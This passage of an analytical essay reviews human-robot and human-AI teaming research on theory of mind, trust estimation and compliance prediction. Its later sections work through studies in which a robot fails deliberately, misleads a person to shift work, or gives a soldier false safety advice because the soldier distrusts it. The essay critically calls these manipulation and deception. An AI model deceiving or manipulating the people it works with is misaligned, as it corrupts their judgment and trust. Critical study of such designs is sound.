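| Mission status ("There are 3 minutes left.") | 6.5% | 0.252 | 0.173 |
| Information sharing (such as a victim visible on the map) | 3.2% | 0.322 | 0.310 |

The type of message the programs sent most often was correlated with lower scores, and the rarest of the three types was correlated with higher scores. Both correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of the variation in scores associated with that type of message, about 10 percent for information sharing and 6 percent for motivation.

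The programs chose messages in response to what teams did, not at random, so poor play could have caused the motivational messages that Williams and colleagues say "negatively impacted team performance". Bendell and colleagues found that, among teams with one of the programs, a larger share of reminders about marker blocks went with fewer blocks placed (r = −0.599). The most likely reason is that the program reminded teams that weren't placing blocks. Motivational messages may likewise have gone to teams that were already struggling.

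The three correlations also depend on one another, because shares of a total must add up to 100 percent. A team that received a larger share of cheers received a smaller share of everything else, so the harm from cheering and the benefit from information could be partly the same effect.

Players may also have suffered from the interruptions, whatever the messages said. The number of motivational messages a team received was strongly correlated with the total number of messages (r = 0.905), while the other two types showed no such relationship. In one mission, the advisor sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, or about once every 24 seconds, and "Great job adapting your behavior!" another 11 times. If the two papers counted messages in the same way, that mission alone accounts for about 8 percent of all the motivational messages in the study. However, Williams and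 colleagues found in their companion paper that the total number of messages was not significantly related to score. More messages were associated only with a shorter delay between finding a victim and rescuing it.

Differences among the programs could also produce the pattern, since some sent many cheers and others none. If the programs that cheered most happened to have weaker teams, cheering would be associated with low scores even if it had no effect. Bendell and colleagues checked each program separately and still found negative relationships for three of the six. They warn that false positives are likely, because each program had about 14 teams and they did not correct for the number of tests. One of the three was the Southern California program, which could congratulate a player only once per mission, so a high share of motivational messages there mostly means that the program sent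 few others.

The statistical tests were also lenient. A one-tailed test checks for a correlation in only one direction, which halves the p-value when the result is in that direction. This is legitimate if researchers choose the direction before seeing the data. Williams and colleagues tested motivation for a negative correlation, although designers send encouragement because they expect it to help. In the companion paper, Williams and colleagues tested one correlation of −0.286 once in each direction, and reported p-values of 0.997 and then 0.003.

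A two-tailed test would double the p-value for motivation and score from 0.010 to 0.020, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the analysis included nine correlations between messages and results, and a simple correction for nine tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006. The link between information sharing and score meets that threshold, but the link between motivation and score does not. At least one published p-value, 0.521 for a correlation of 0.069, can't come from the one-tailed test described, because a one-tailed test for a positive correlation gives a p-value below 0.5 whenever the correlation is positive.

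Messages that most openly used theory of mind, such as "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim", made up 14.5 percent of the total. Teams that received more of them tended to score lower (r = −0.286), but the share of a team's messages that were of this kind had almost no relation to its score (r = −0.076). Players apparently gained little from being told what they or their teammates were thinking, perhaps because they already knew. A program's inferences about players' thinking may still have helped it decide when to speak, but this analysis could not detect that because it sorted messages by their wording.

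### Study 4: a score that did not explain trust

In Study 4, three players had ten minutes in the field to dispose of bombs. They could also go to a shop to plan and buy tools, and the clock stopped while they were there. Some bombs needed red, green and blue tools in a set order, and no player could carry more than two colors. The first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a player who started on a three-color bomb with no teammate nearby would set it off. The task therefore rewarded players for knowing which tools their teammates were carrying.

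The two advisors were RITA, from Dynamic Object Language Labs and MIT, and ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon University. They pointed out gaps in what teammates knew and suggested ways for them to back one another up, but had no information about the field that the players had not already come across. Players could answer by choosing from a list of replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* analyzes 1,095 completed missions by 276 people and reports no clear performance benefit from the advisors over what human-only teams might be expected to achieve.

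After each mission, players rated statements about their team and their advisor on a seven-point scale. The analysis used four statements about the advisor:

- its recommendations improved the team's score
- its recommendations improved the team's coordination
- the player felt comfortable depending on it
- it was trustworthy

The researchers then tested whether the team's score explained the link between the players' traits and their ratings. Experienced gamers, for example, might score higher and therefore rate everything more favorably. The score explained part of the link for ratings of the team, since players thought better of their teams after a good mission. It had no significant effect on how they rated the advisor, including its trustworthiness.

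This doesn't necessarily mean that the players' trust was badly calibrated. Good results are some evidence of good advice, but team score is only a rough measure of advice quality, because an advisor may give excellent advice to three people who are bad at the game. If an advisor's advice was about equally good in every mission, players with perfectly calibrated trust would have rated the advisor about the same after good missions and bad ones.

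The players may also have judged the advisor separately from the team, giving it no credit for success and no blame for failure. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* considers this possibility and suggests that players may not have regarded the advisor as a teammate at all. The published analysis does not assess how good the advice was, so it can't show whether trust was well calibrated. A test of calibration would give some teams an advisor that is right nine times out of ten and others one that is right six times out of ten, then check whether the first group trusted their advisor more.

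The players' traits give more reason for concern. Teams that had done well on tests before the game rated the advisors as more trustworthy, and their scores in the game did not explain the difference. That extra trust may have been justified, because strong teams seemed to make better use of suggestions about sharing the workload. If it wasn't, part of it came from the players' own traits rather than from anything the advisor did. The effect was small in any case, with the two dimensions of the players' profiles accounting for about 6 and 4 percent of the variation in the four ratings taken together.

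In Study 3, too, greater trust did not go with higher scores. Pynadath and colleagues report that players trusted human advisors much more than AI ones, even though human advisors brought no significant improvement over having none. Players distrusted all six programs, but they distrusted the Southern California one least, and its teams had the lowest scores. That program also sent the fewest messages, so it had the fewest chances to annoy players.

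If players really don't connect an advisor with their results, a manipulative advisor could make a team slightly worse in every mission without the scores reducing the team's trust in it, because the players would blame themselves or one another. This is an inference from correlations in a game, and neither study included an advisor that gave bad advice on purpose.

The sample also makes the results somewhat less certain. One person played 131 missions, and more than half of the missions came from teams that had already played together, but the main analysis treats every mission as a separate team. The players were mostly men, with an average age of 20. The advisors kept no record of earlier missions, so someone playing for the hundredth time got the same sort of advice as a beginner. This could lower the advisor's ratings regardless of how the mission went.

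### Profiles of the players

The Central Florida group designed its profiles to give a program a first picture of people it has never worked with. Human teammates learn each other's strengths over many shared tasks, and the profile substitutes for that experience. In Study 3, the developers built the profiles into their programs to varying degrees.

The version in Study 4 has two dimensions. Taskwork potential combines a questionnaire on sense of direction with one on video-game experience. Teamwork potential combines three measures:

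- a test of reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes
- a scale of sociable dominance, which predicts how readily someone thinks about teammates and speaks to them directly
- a scale of psychological collectivism, which covers a person's concern for a group's well-being and willingness to follow what it has agreed

A player has high potential on a dimension if they score above the median on at least two of its measures. Taskwork has only two measures, so a player needs both. A team counts as high on a dimension if most of its members have high potential on it. For example, if two of three members have high taskwork potential but only one has high teamwork potential, the team counts as high in taskwork and low in teamwork.

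In the beep signal example, the program started with a probability of 0.5 that the player understood the signal. A profile would let an advisor start with a better guess, such as a lower probability for someone who has hardly ever played a video game. It could also suggest what kind of help to give. A player with a poor sense of direction might welcome a reminder to use the map. If the engineer seldom speaks up, the advisor could prompt a teammate to ask the engineer which rooms are unsafe.

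A manipulator could use the same scores to choose targets. A player low in sociable dominance may be less likely to question a false message aloud, so the others would have less chance to correct it. A player high in collectivism may go along with a request that the advisor presents as already agreed by the team. Before sending any messages, a program could also use the profile to make a weak guess about who will believe it. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a summary of the group's profiling research, reports that high-potential teams performed better and viewed their AI advisor more positively, much as in Study 4.

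Nobody in ASIST tested these harmful uses. The profiles are also crude. Three of the five measures of a player's potential are questionnaires about general attitudes or abilities, and a player just above the median gets the same label as one at the top. The resulting errors matter more to an advisor, which has to help the particular team it is given, than to a manipulator who has many possible targets and needs only a few of them to respond.

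### Whether the tasks needed theory of mind

Nikolos Gurney, who helped build the Southern California advisor, argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that players could excel at the tasks without rich social interaction, which left the advisors' theory of mind "largely redundant". Gurney proposes that a program should model other minds only when that is worth the computation, which requires two conditions. The parties must know different things, and the program must either be unable to find a good solution by direct analysis or believe that it reasons much better or much worse than the other party.

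Study 3 met the first condition because each role had information that the other two lacked. But the players could talk, so a transporter who wanted to know whether a room was safe could ask the engineer, which was easier than working out what the engineer believed, and an advisor that inferred the answer would save the team only one question.

The results for human advisors fit Gurney's explanation, since people have a full theory of mind and their advice still did not significantly raise scores. But the small groups explain that result just as well, and Gurney did not test his explanation with a version of the task in which players had to infer one another's beliefs. He also helped build the advisor whose teams scored lowest, which gives him some reason to blame the task. He does add that the ASIST agents made valuable contributions.

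If Gurney is right, the scores from Study 3 are poor evidence of whether social modeling helps teams, so the lack of a clear benefit does not count against it. The accuracy results from the first two studies would still hold, because a program can infer a belief correctly even if no one needs the inference. The findings on trust would also hold, but would look somewhat worse, since strong teams gave more trust to advisors whose special ability hardly mattered.

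Gurney built the 2026 model for conflict, with funding from the Army Research Office. The paper lists the dual-use potential of such modeling against adversaries as a priority for later ethical work but does not analyze it.

A separate experiment, funded by DARPA and the Air Force, more directly tested the value of modeling the person. In *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) had 214 people play a simple online bomb-disposal game. In each round, the player chose between defusing a bomb alone and calling for help. The right choice depended on the type of bomb, the distance to teammates and the time left.

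The program learned from each player's choices which of these factors the player considered, and it predicted the next choice with 86.4 percent accuracy. When it predicted with high confidence that a player would depart from an expert program's choice, it recommended the expert's choice and explained it by pointing to a factor the player had overlooked. A second group received expert recommendations equally often but at random moments, a third received general tips, and a fourth received nothing. The group whose advice was based on the personal model did significantly better than each of the others.

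The model made almost no difference to immediate compliance. Players followed 86.9 percent of the recommendations with it and 90.1 percent without it. But players began to consider the recommended factor in later choices after 48.1 percent of the personalized messages, compared with 22.7 percent of the others. Part of this gap may exist because the other messages were sent at random moments and would sometimes have explained a factor the player already used. The result is still better evidence than any in Study 3 that a model of a person makes advice more effective. It does not show whether players would have resisted bad advice, and a compliance rate of about 90 percent gives little reason to assume they would.

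### Coaching when teammates cannot talk

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, tested a coach on tasks that come closer to what Gurney asks for, because the teammates had no way to communicate. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the study, and the researchers had surgery, aviation and disaster response in mind. Each participant was paired with a simulated robot on a website. In the first task, the two had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, lifting each one together. They could move the boxes in any order they agreed on, but each could see only part of the area. In the second task, they had to rescue seven flood victims, sometimes together and sometimes apart.

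Forty other people had played the games earlier while marking where they intended to go next, and the system learned from their records how intentions show up in movement. During a game, Socratic estimated what each partner intended and calculated the score the team could expect. It then calculated the expected score if both partners followed the best shared plan, and intervened when

g(best plan) − g(estimated intentions) > c + δ

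Here g is the expected score, c is the penalty for an interruption and δ is a safety margin. In the box task, c was 1 and δ was 5, so Socratic intervened only when the team's expected gain from its advice was more than six points. It then paused the game and recommended an action, which the player could ignore.

Thirty people played with the coach and 30 without. Those with the coach averaged 90.8 points in the box task, against 78.6 for those without, and rescued an average of 6.1 victims, against 5.3. Both differences were statistically significant. Scores in the box task also varied much less with the coach, which suggests that it mainly prevented the worst games, in which the partners waited at different boxes. The coach intervened an average of only 3.9 times in the box task and 2.3 times in the flood task.

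The comparison with ASIST is not entirely fair. Socratic saw the whole area, including the parts hidden from the player, while the ASIST advisors did not. Socratic's control group had no coach, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of inferring intentions from the benefit of seeing the map. A coach that announced which box to lift first, without modeling anyone, might have achieved much of the gain.

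Participants rated the coach on statements that included whether it was trustworthy, and their ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 in the box task and 3.28 in the flood task. They gave these ratings without seeing most of what the coach's recommendations depended on. A coach with the same information but a different reward could send a player to the wrong box, and the player would find it hard to tell this from an honest mistake.

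## Measuring a teammate's trust, and a robot that failed on purpose

The ASIST experimenters measured trust by asking players about it after a mission. A robot that adapts to a teammate's trust has to estimate it during the work, when the teammate has no time to fill in a form. So researchers have built models that infer trust from the robot's successes and failures and from how the person responds to them. A robot with such a model can also choose actions for their effect on trust.

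### Estimating trust from the robot's record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that the robot knows only approximately. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over that range whose shape depends on two counts. The count α grows with the person's good experiences of the robot, and β grows with the bad ones. The best single estimate of trust is

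trust = α / (α + β)

A success adds a weight to α, and a failure adds a different weight to β. Each person has their own weights and starting counts. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, the failure weight was larger, which fits earlier experiments on trust in automation.

In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weights at 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With made-up starting counts of 60 and 40, three successes and a failure give:

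| Event | α | β | Estimated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Success | 100 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Success | 120 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 120 | 90 | 0.57 |

The single failure lowers trust by more than the three successes raised it, and the robot would need eight more successes to bring trust back above 0.75. Failures lower trust less as experience builds up. If the counts before the failure had been ten times larger, trust would have fallen only from 0.75 to 0.73.

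If a robot keeps succeeding 90 percent of the time, estimated trust in it eventually settles at 0.78 with these weights. It would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures counted equally. So if a trust score can be read as an expected success rate, a person who weighs failures more heavily will keep undertrusting the robot however long they work together. A designer who wanted trust to match the robot's reliability could have the robot remind people of its overall record.

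Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones, rating their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because Guo and Yang removed behavioral inputs, such as a person's interventions, from the older ones. The new model also still needs occasional trust ratings from the person. When it had only every 25th rating, its error rose to 0.085. The Army Research Laboratory partly funded the work.

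Some people don't fit the model well. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had 45 people at the University of Michigan play a soldier searching 100 houses with a drone. At each house the drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armored vehicle first, which took about ten seconds but protected the soldier. The researchers grouped the players by the model's error in predicting their trust and by their average trust, and found the same three types that Guo and Yang had seen in the surveillance data. "Bayesian decision makers" raised and lowered their trust roughly as the model predicted, "oscillators" changed theirs too quickly for the model to predict accurately, and "disbelievers" kept theirs low throughout.

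Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other players before the task began, and they were less extroverted than the oscillators. Bhat and colleagues suggest that such traits could help predict a person's type, but they did not test this on new people, and 45 players divided into three groups is a small sample for comparing personalities. Prediction error was one of the two measures used to group players, so the label "oscillator" partly means that the model predicted that person poorly. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the study, and one of its authors works at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

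### Predicting who will comply

Designers often want to predict how a person will respond to a machine before the two have worked together, and a common method is a trust questionnaire. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, compared one popular questionnaire with a much simpler measure, whether the person followed the machine's first recommendation. The questionnaire has 12 statements, one of which is that most people are honest in their dealings with others. The researchers used data from three earlier experiments in which a simulated robot entered buildings ahead of the participant and recommended whether to put on protective gear.

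| Participants | Later compliance of people who followed the first recommendation | Later compliance per extra point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 198 online | 8.6 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| 53 West Point cadets | 4.3 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| 148 online | 11.5 percentage points higher | About 5 percentage points lower |

In the last experiment, every participant saw the robot make its first mistake at the sixth building. Participants who followed its advice at the seventh building complied about 19 percentage points more often at the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not.

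The evidence from the cadets is weaker. Their compliance over the whole first mission should be more informative than a single choice, but it did not predict their later compliance at all, perhaps because a different robot accompanied them on each mission. The questionnaire was also unlikely to work well, because it asks about trust in other people and its designers made it for research on online shopping. A questionnaire about trust in robots might work better. DARPA partly funded the analysis.

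A good predictor of compliance would help protect people from overtrust. Someone who follows a robot's advice right after seeing it make a mistake may be relying on it too much, and the robot could show that person its sensor readings or ask for a second check. A manipulator could use the same prediction to find the people who will most readily accept a false recommendation, and to put more pressure on the others.

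A manipulator has an easier job than someone trying to prevent overtrust, because the manipulator only needs to know who complies. Preventing overtrust requires knowing whether people comply when the machine is wrong, and a high compliance rate doesn't show that. Even the least reliable robot in the three experiments was right 80 percent of the time, so following it was usually sensible.

People also can't easily withhold this information, because they have to make a first choice to work with the robot, whereas they could refuse to fill in a questionnaire. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) describes machine-learning models that predict from body language how people want a nearby robot to move. The models could adjust the robot's speed and distance without direct feedback from the user. This would spare workers many interruptions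 but give them less chance to notice the assessment and object to it.

### A robot that plans around trust

An estimate of trust becomes more powerful once a robot can plan with it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP in which the hidden variable is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. A robot arm and a person clear a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot chooses which object to reach for next, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team scores points as follows:

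| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot updates its estimate of trust after each object, based on what the person did and whether the robot succeeded. It chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the team's points at one step and γ is 0.99, so that later points count slightly less. The formula gives no reward for high trust or for accurate trust. Trust matters to the robot only because it affects whether the person steps in.

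Chen and colleagues modeled that decision too. If the person believes that the robot will succeed with probability b, the chance that the person lets it continue is

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When b is 0.6, this gives a 14 percent chance that the person will let the robot try the wine glass. The chance rises to 86 percent when b is 0.9. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty, so the person will probably let the robot try one even when trust is low.

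The researchers fitted the model to the responses of 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Including trust improved the model's fit only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4 instead of −156.4), even though it doubled the number of coefficients for each object. Later experiments, with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory with a real robot, provided stronger evidence. About half of each group worked with the trust-aware robot, and the rest worked with a robot that did not account for trust and started with the wine glass because it was worth the most points.

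The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people stepped in 31 percent less often for the glass and 54 percent less often for the can than with the other robot. With the real robot, they stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so it deserved the extra trust. But an arm that was good with bottles and bad with glasses could use the same sequence to gain trust it did not deserve, because moving three bottles safely is little evidence that it can handle a wine glass.

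Funding came from Singapore's Ministry of Education, the National University of Singapore, the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then asked what the robot should do if it was likely to break the glass. They assumed that it would fail with the glass 90 percent of the time and allowed it to fail deliberately with any object. They simulated this with the model they had already fitted. The paper's abstract mentions the deliberate failures right after the human experiments, but no participant worked with a robot that failed in order to lower their trust.

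In the simulation, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is already low, so it doesn't need to fail. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles. By the time it reaches for the glass, the person has probably lost enough trust to step in.

Failing on purpose can improve the team's expected score. If the person lets the robot try the glass, the team can expect to lose 7.8 points (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), and if the person steps in, it loses nothing. For this simulation, Chen and colleagues had cut the value of a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so failing with all three bottles lost the team at most 0.9 points. Ignoring the small discount, the failures are worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot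 try the glass. At the original value of 1 point per bottle, that reduction would have to be about 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that maximized points averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximized trust. The simulation supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that maximizing trust can harm performance, but the gain from deliberate failure was small, at about 0.3 points. The robot that maximized trust took the more honest approach of reaching for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in. In an earlier simulation, where it could not fail deliberately, the robot that maximized points also reached for the glass first.

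### Whether the staged failure is manipulation

There is a reasonable case for letting the robot fail on purpose. A person who lets this arm pick up a wine glass trusts it too much, because it will drop nine glasses out of ten. After the robot fails with the bottles, the person steps in, as someone who knew its true abilities would. Nothing breaks, and the robot and the person are working toward the same score. Flight instructors do something similar when they simulate an engine failure for a student pilot.

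But student pilots know that instructors simulate failures, while the person at the table doesn't know the robot is failing on purpose and will naturally conclude that its arm can't hold a bottle, which is false. The person's trust becomes more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles. The robot can't account for this loss of accuracy because its model represents trust in everything the robot does as a single number, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

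The staged failure is manipulation because it exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. People sensibly treat a failure as evidence of what a machine can't do, so the robot can give them a false belief by failing on purpose. The failure is also deception, in the sense that applies to software, because the planner selects it for the effect of that false belief on the score. The benefit to the team may justify the failure, but it is still manipulative and deceptive.

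A defender could answer that the failures do carry information, because the robot fails with the bottles only when it expects to drop the glass. Someone who knew this could read a dropped bottle as a warning. This seems right, and it means that the objection depends on whether the team knows in advance that the robot gives warnings this way. A dropped bottle is a clumsy signal if they know and a trick if they don't. But telling people that some failures are staged will also make it harder for them to recognize a real one.

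Chen and colleagues assume that people "will not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose". A staged failure works only while this is true, and each one that people discover would make them more likely to expect deception. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) call it manipulative for a robot to pursue task points at the expense of trust. Their study, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, was funded partly by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. But losing trust can't be the whole test of manipulation, because a robot that honestly admits a weakness loses trust too.

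### Asking for help instead

The simulated arm could not speak or leave the glass for the person. If it could have asked the person to take the glass, and the person had agreed, the team would have avoided the expected loss of 7.8 points and kept the points for the bottles. The case for deliberate failure therefore depends largely on the designers not giving the arm a way to ask.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested a robot that could ask for help. Participants supervised a simulated arm collecting objects from grocery shelves. The arm succeeded 97 percent of the time with easy objects and 75 percent when obstacles were in the way. A success earned 3 points and a failure lost 4. The team got 1 point if the robot asked for help and none if the person interrupted without being asked.

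In data from 33 people, supervisors let the robot try a difficult object 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low. The best policy for the robot was to ask for help with difficult objects unless it was at least 73 percent sure that trust was high. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. They reported more trust in the robot that asked, and their median score was 84 with it and 69 with the other.

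The researchers explain the policy partly as a way of building trust, but the evidence for that is thin. They estimate that a request for help turns low trust into high trust 13 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points. The points the robot earns right away are enough to explain the policy. When the robot is 73 percent sure that trust is high, the supervisor will let it try about 80 percent of the time, and an attempt is then worth 1 point on average, the same as the robot gets for asking for help.

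This robot asks for help when people trust it too little to let it work, whereas people trusted the wine-glass robot too much. Neither experiment compared an honest request with a staged failure when people trusted the robot too much. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the study, and Rovira works at the US Military Academy at West Point.

### What a robot says after a real failure

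Robots also fail without meaning to, and researchers on trust repair study what they should say afterwards. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people decide, 60 times each, whether to send a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine or to steer it themselves. The robot failed a quarter of the time when working alone and then gave one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how each message affected trust:

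| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial ("I didn't make a mistake") | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, with the remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial preserved trust best. The researchers advise against using it when the robot is at fault, but they plan to use the model to compute an optimal policy for managing trust. A planner rewarded only for high trust would choose denial whenever trust was already high, whether or not the denial was true.

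The scoring also makes it doubtful that high trust was worth preserving. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. With a failure rate of one in four, sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points. Unless the time saved benefited participants in some other way, those who sent the robot alone trusted it too much, and the messages that kept their trust high led them to continue making the worse choice.

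The percentages are uncertain because each message would have followed only about 60 failures even if all 16 people had always sent the robot. A program also generated the failures at random, so none of the explanations described a real cause. This weakness is common in the field. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) notes that much of the research on trust in robots has used scripted behavior, simulations or robots that a hidden person controls. Real improvement also seems to matter, since *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports that people were more willing to trust a robot again when it backed up its apology with better behavior.

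The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation partly funded the delivery study, which also had a West Point coauthor.

### When the robot has a different objective

Chen and colleagues' robot misled people to raise a shared score. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out what happens when the person and the robot have different goals. In their example, a person and a robot set a table in two turns. Both aim to get more plates on the table, but each also aims to have the other carry them. The person doesn't know how much effort the robot needs to carry plates and has to judge this from its actions.

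If the person knew the robot's true costs, the robot would carry all four plates, scoring 2.4 while the person scored 4. A robot that models the person as trusting brings just one plate. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. The robot misleads the person because it has a model of how the person learns and an objective the person doesn't share, though nobody programmed it to mislead.

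Knowing more about the robot helps only a person who also suspects it of acting to create an impression. In a version where the person starts out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot, the single plate still fools a trusting person but not a suspicious one, so with a suspicious person the robot does better to carry all four.

A recent robot car treats influence and trust as quantities to trade against each other. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a car that has to merge in front of the same driver again and again. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way stop letting it in. The car therefore estimates how strongly the driver expects it to yield, and picks its movements partly by the cost

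β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost is low when the driver can't tell what the car will do, and the trust cost is low when the car is predictable and accommodating. Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, merging 20 times with each. One version kept β at 0, one kept it at 1, and the third switched it to 1 whenever too few merges succeeded or the driver seemed to expect the car to yield.

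The switching version got drivers to yield about as well as the always unpredictable one. On a seven-point scale, the median rating of trust in the car's safety was 5 for the predictable version, 3 for the switching version and 2 for the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues describe this as preserving trust, although 3 is below the middle of the scale. They also ran the switching version on a real vehicle. The National Science Foundation and a University of Illinois center funded the work, with no defense agency involved.

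All three versions had the same limit on collision risk, so the drivers' lower trust probably came from the unpredictability, not a looser safety rule. The trust cost only limits how much the car will do to keep drivers unsure. It doesn't measure whether they trust the car as much as its safety record warrants.

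## A simulated scout robot that gave false advice

Unlike the table-setting robot and the merging car, which misled people whose goals differed from their own, a robot in a simulation funded by the Army Research Laboratory gave false advice to a teammate whose goals it shared completely. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes the simulation, in which a soldier and a scout robot search 15 sites in a town. The robot enters each site first, estimates the chance of a threat, and recommends that the soldier either put on heavy protective gear or go in without it. The gear prevents almost all injury but takes a long time to put on. The soldier's only other information is an intelligence report from before the mission, which is usually less accurate than the robot's scan.

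The robot chooses its advice to minimize a weighted sum of the soldier's injuries and the team's time. The sum doesn't include honesty or trust. The robot estimates the soldier's trust only to predict how the soldier will respond to a recommendation.

### Two models of a distrustful soldier

The simulation uses the Beta trust model and sets the soldier's chance of following a recommendation equal to their trust in the robot. At a trust of 0.2, the soldier follows one recommendation in five on average. The robot's designers make one of two assumptions about what the soldier does the other four times.

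Under "disuse", the soldier ignores the robot and relies on the intelligence report. If the report puts the danger at 0.7, the soldier wears the gear with probability 0.7. Under "reverse psychology", the soldier does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Most earlier research assumed disuse. To support the other model, Guo and colleagues cite psychological work on how people deal with one another. But psychologists mainly use "reverse psychology" to mean the tactic of arguing for the opposite of what one wants. Evidence that people use this tactic doesn't establish that distrustful people regularly do the opposite of what a machine recommends.

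### One site, worked through

The injury and time penalties below come from the simulation. The totals weight injury at 1 and time at 0.1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Situation | Injury | Time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, gear on | 1 | 300 | 31 |
| Threat, no gear | 100 | 50 | 105 |
| No threat, gear on | 0 | 250 | 25 |
| No threat, no gear | 0 | 30 | 3 |

Suppose the robot is certain that a site holds a threat and estimates the soldier's trust at 0.2. Under reverse psychology, the expected costs of its two possible recommendations are:

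- "Wear the gear" (honest): 0.2 × 31 + 0.8 × 105 = 90.2
- "Go in without it" (false): 0.2 × 105 + 0.8 × 31 = 45.8

The false advice halves the expected cost, because four times out of five the soldier rejects it and puts the gear on. Under disuse, with an intelligence report that puts the danger at 0.7, a soldier who ignores the robot costs the team 0.7 × 31 + 0.3 × 105 = 53.2 on average. The comparison then comes out the other way:

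- "Wear the gear" (honest): 0.2 × 31 + 0.8 × 53.2 = 48.8
- "Go in without it" (false): 0.2 × 105 + 0.8 × 53.2 = 63.6

The robot can give false advice without being explicitly programmed to do so. Its planner compares two recommendations and picks the one with the higher expected reward. Whether that recommendation is false depends on how the reward is defined and on the model of the soldier.

With *t* for trust and 74 for the difference between 105 and 31, the amount that false advice saves at this site is

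(1 − 2*t*) × 74 under reverse psychology, and −*t* × 74 under disuse.

The first expression is positive whenever trust is below one half. The second is never positive, because a soldier who ignores the robot acts the same way whatever it recommends, so false advice has an effect only when the soldier follows it. The simulations themselves gave time a weight of 0.2, which changes the two reverse-psychology costs to 100.2 and 70.8 but leaves the threshold at one half.

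The false advice is manipulation in the sense used here, because it works through the soldier's contrariness and gives the soldier no information for judging the danger. The robot also deceives the soldier about its own ability. This is less obvious, because the planner predicts that the soldier will reject the false recommendation, and a soldier who does so ends up properly protected. But the soldier then wrongly believes that the robot is bad at detecting threats. This counts as deception because the belief makes later false advice work better at every site except the last, and the planner takes that benefit into account.

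### How false advice keeps trust low

After each site, the soldier finds out whether there was a threat. If the recommendation matched, the count of good experiences rises by 10, and if it didn't, the count of bad experiences rises by 20. (The 2021 paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, and the 2023 follow-up has them right.)

The simulation's low-trust missions start with counts of 50 and 100, which give a trust of 0.33. Five correct recommendations in a row would raise trust to 0.5, and five wrong ones would lower it to 0.2. At 0.5, a contrary soldier is equally likely to choose either option, so when a threat is certain, the team's average loss is 68 whatever the robot recommends. At 0.2, false advice reduces that loss to 45.8. Honest advice does equally well only when trust reaches 0.8.

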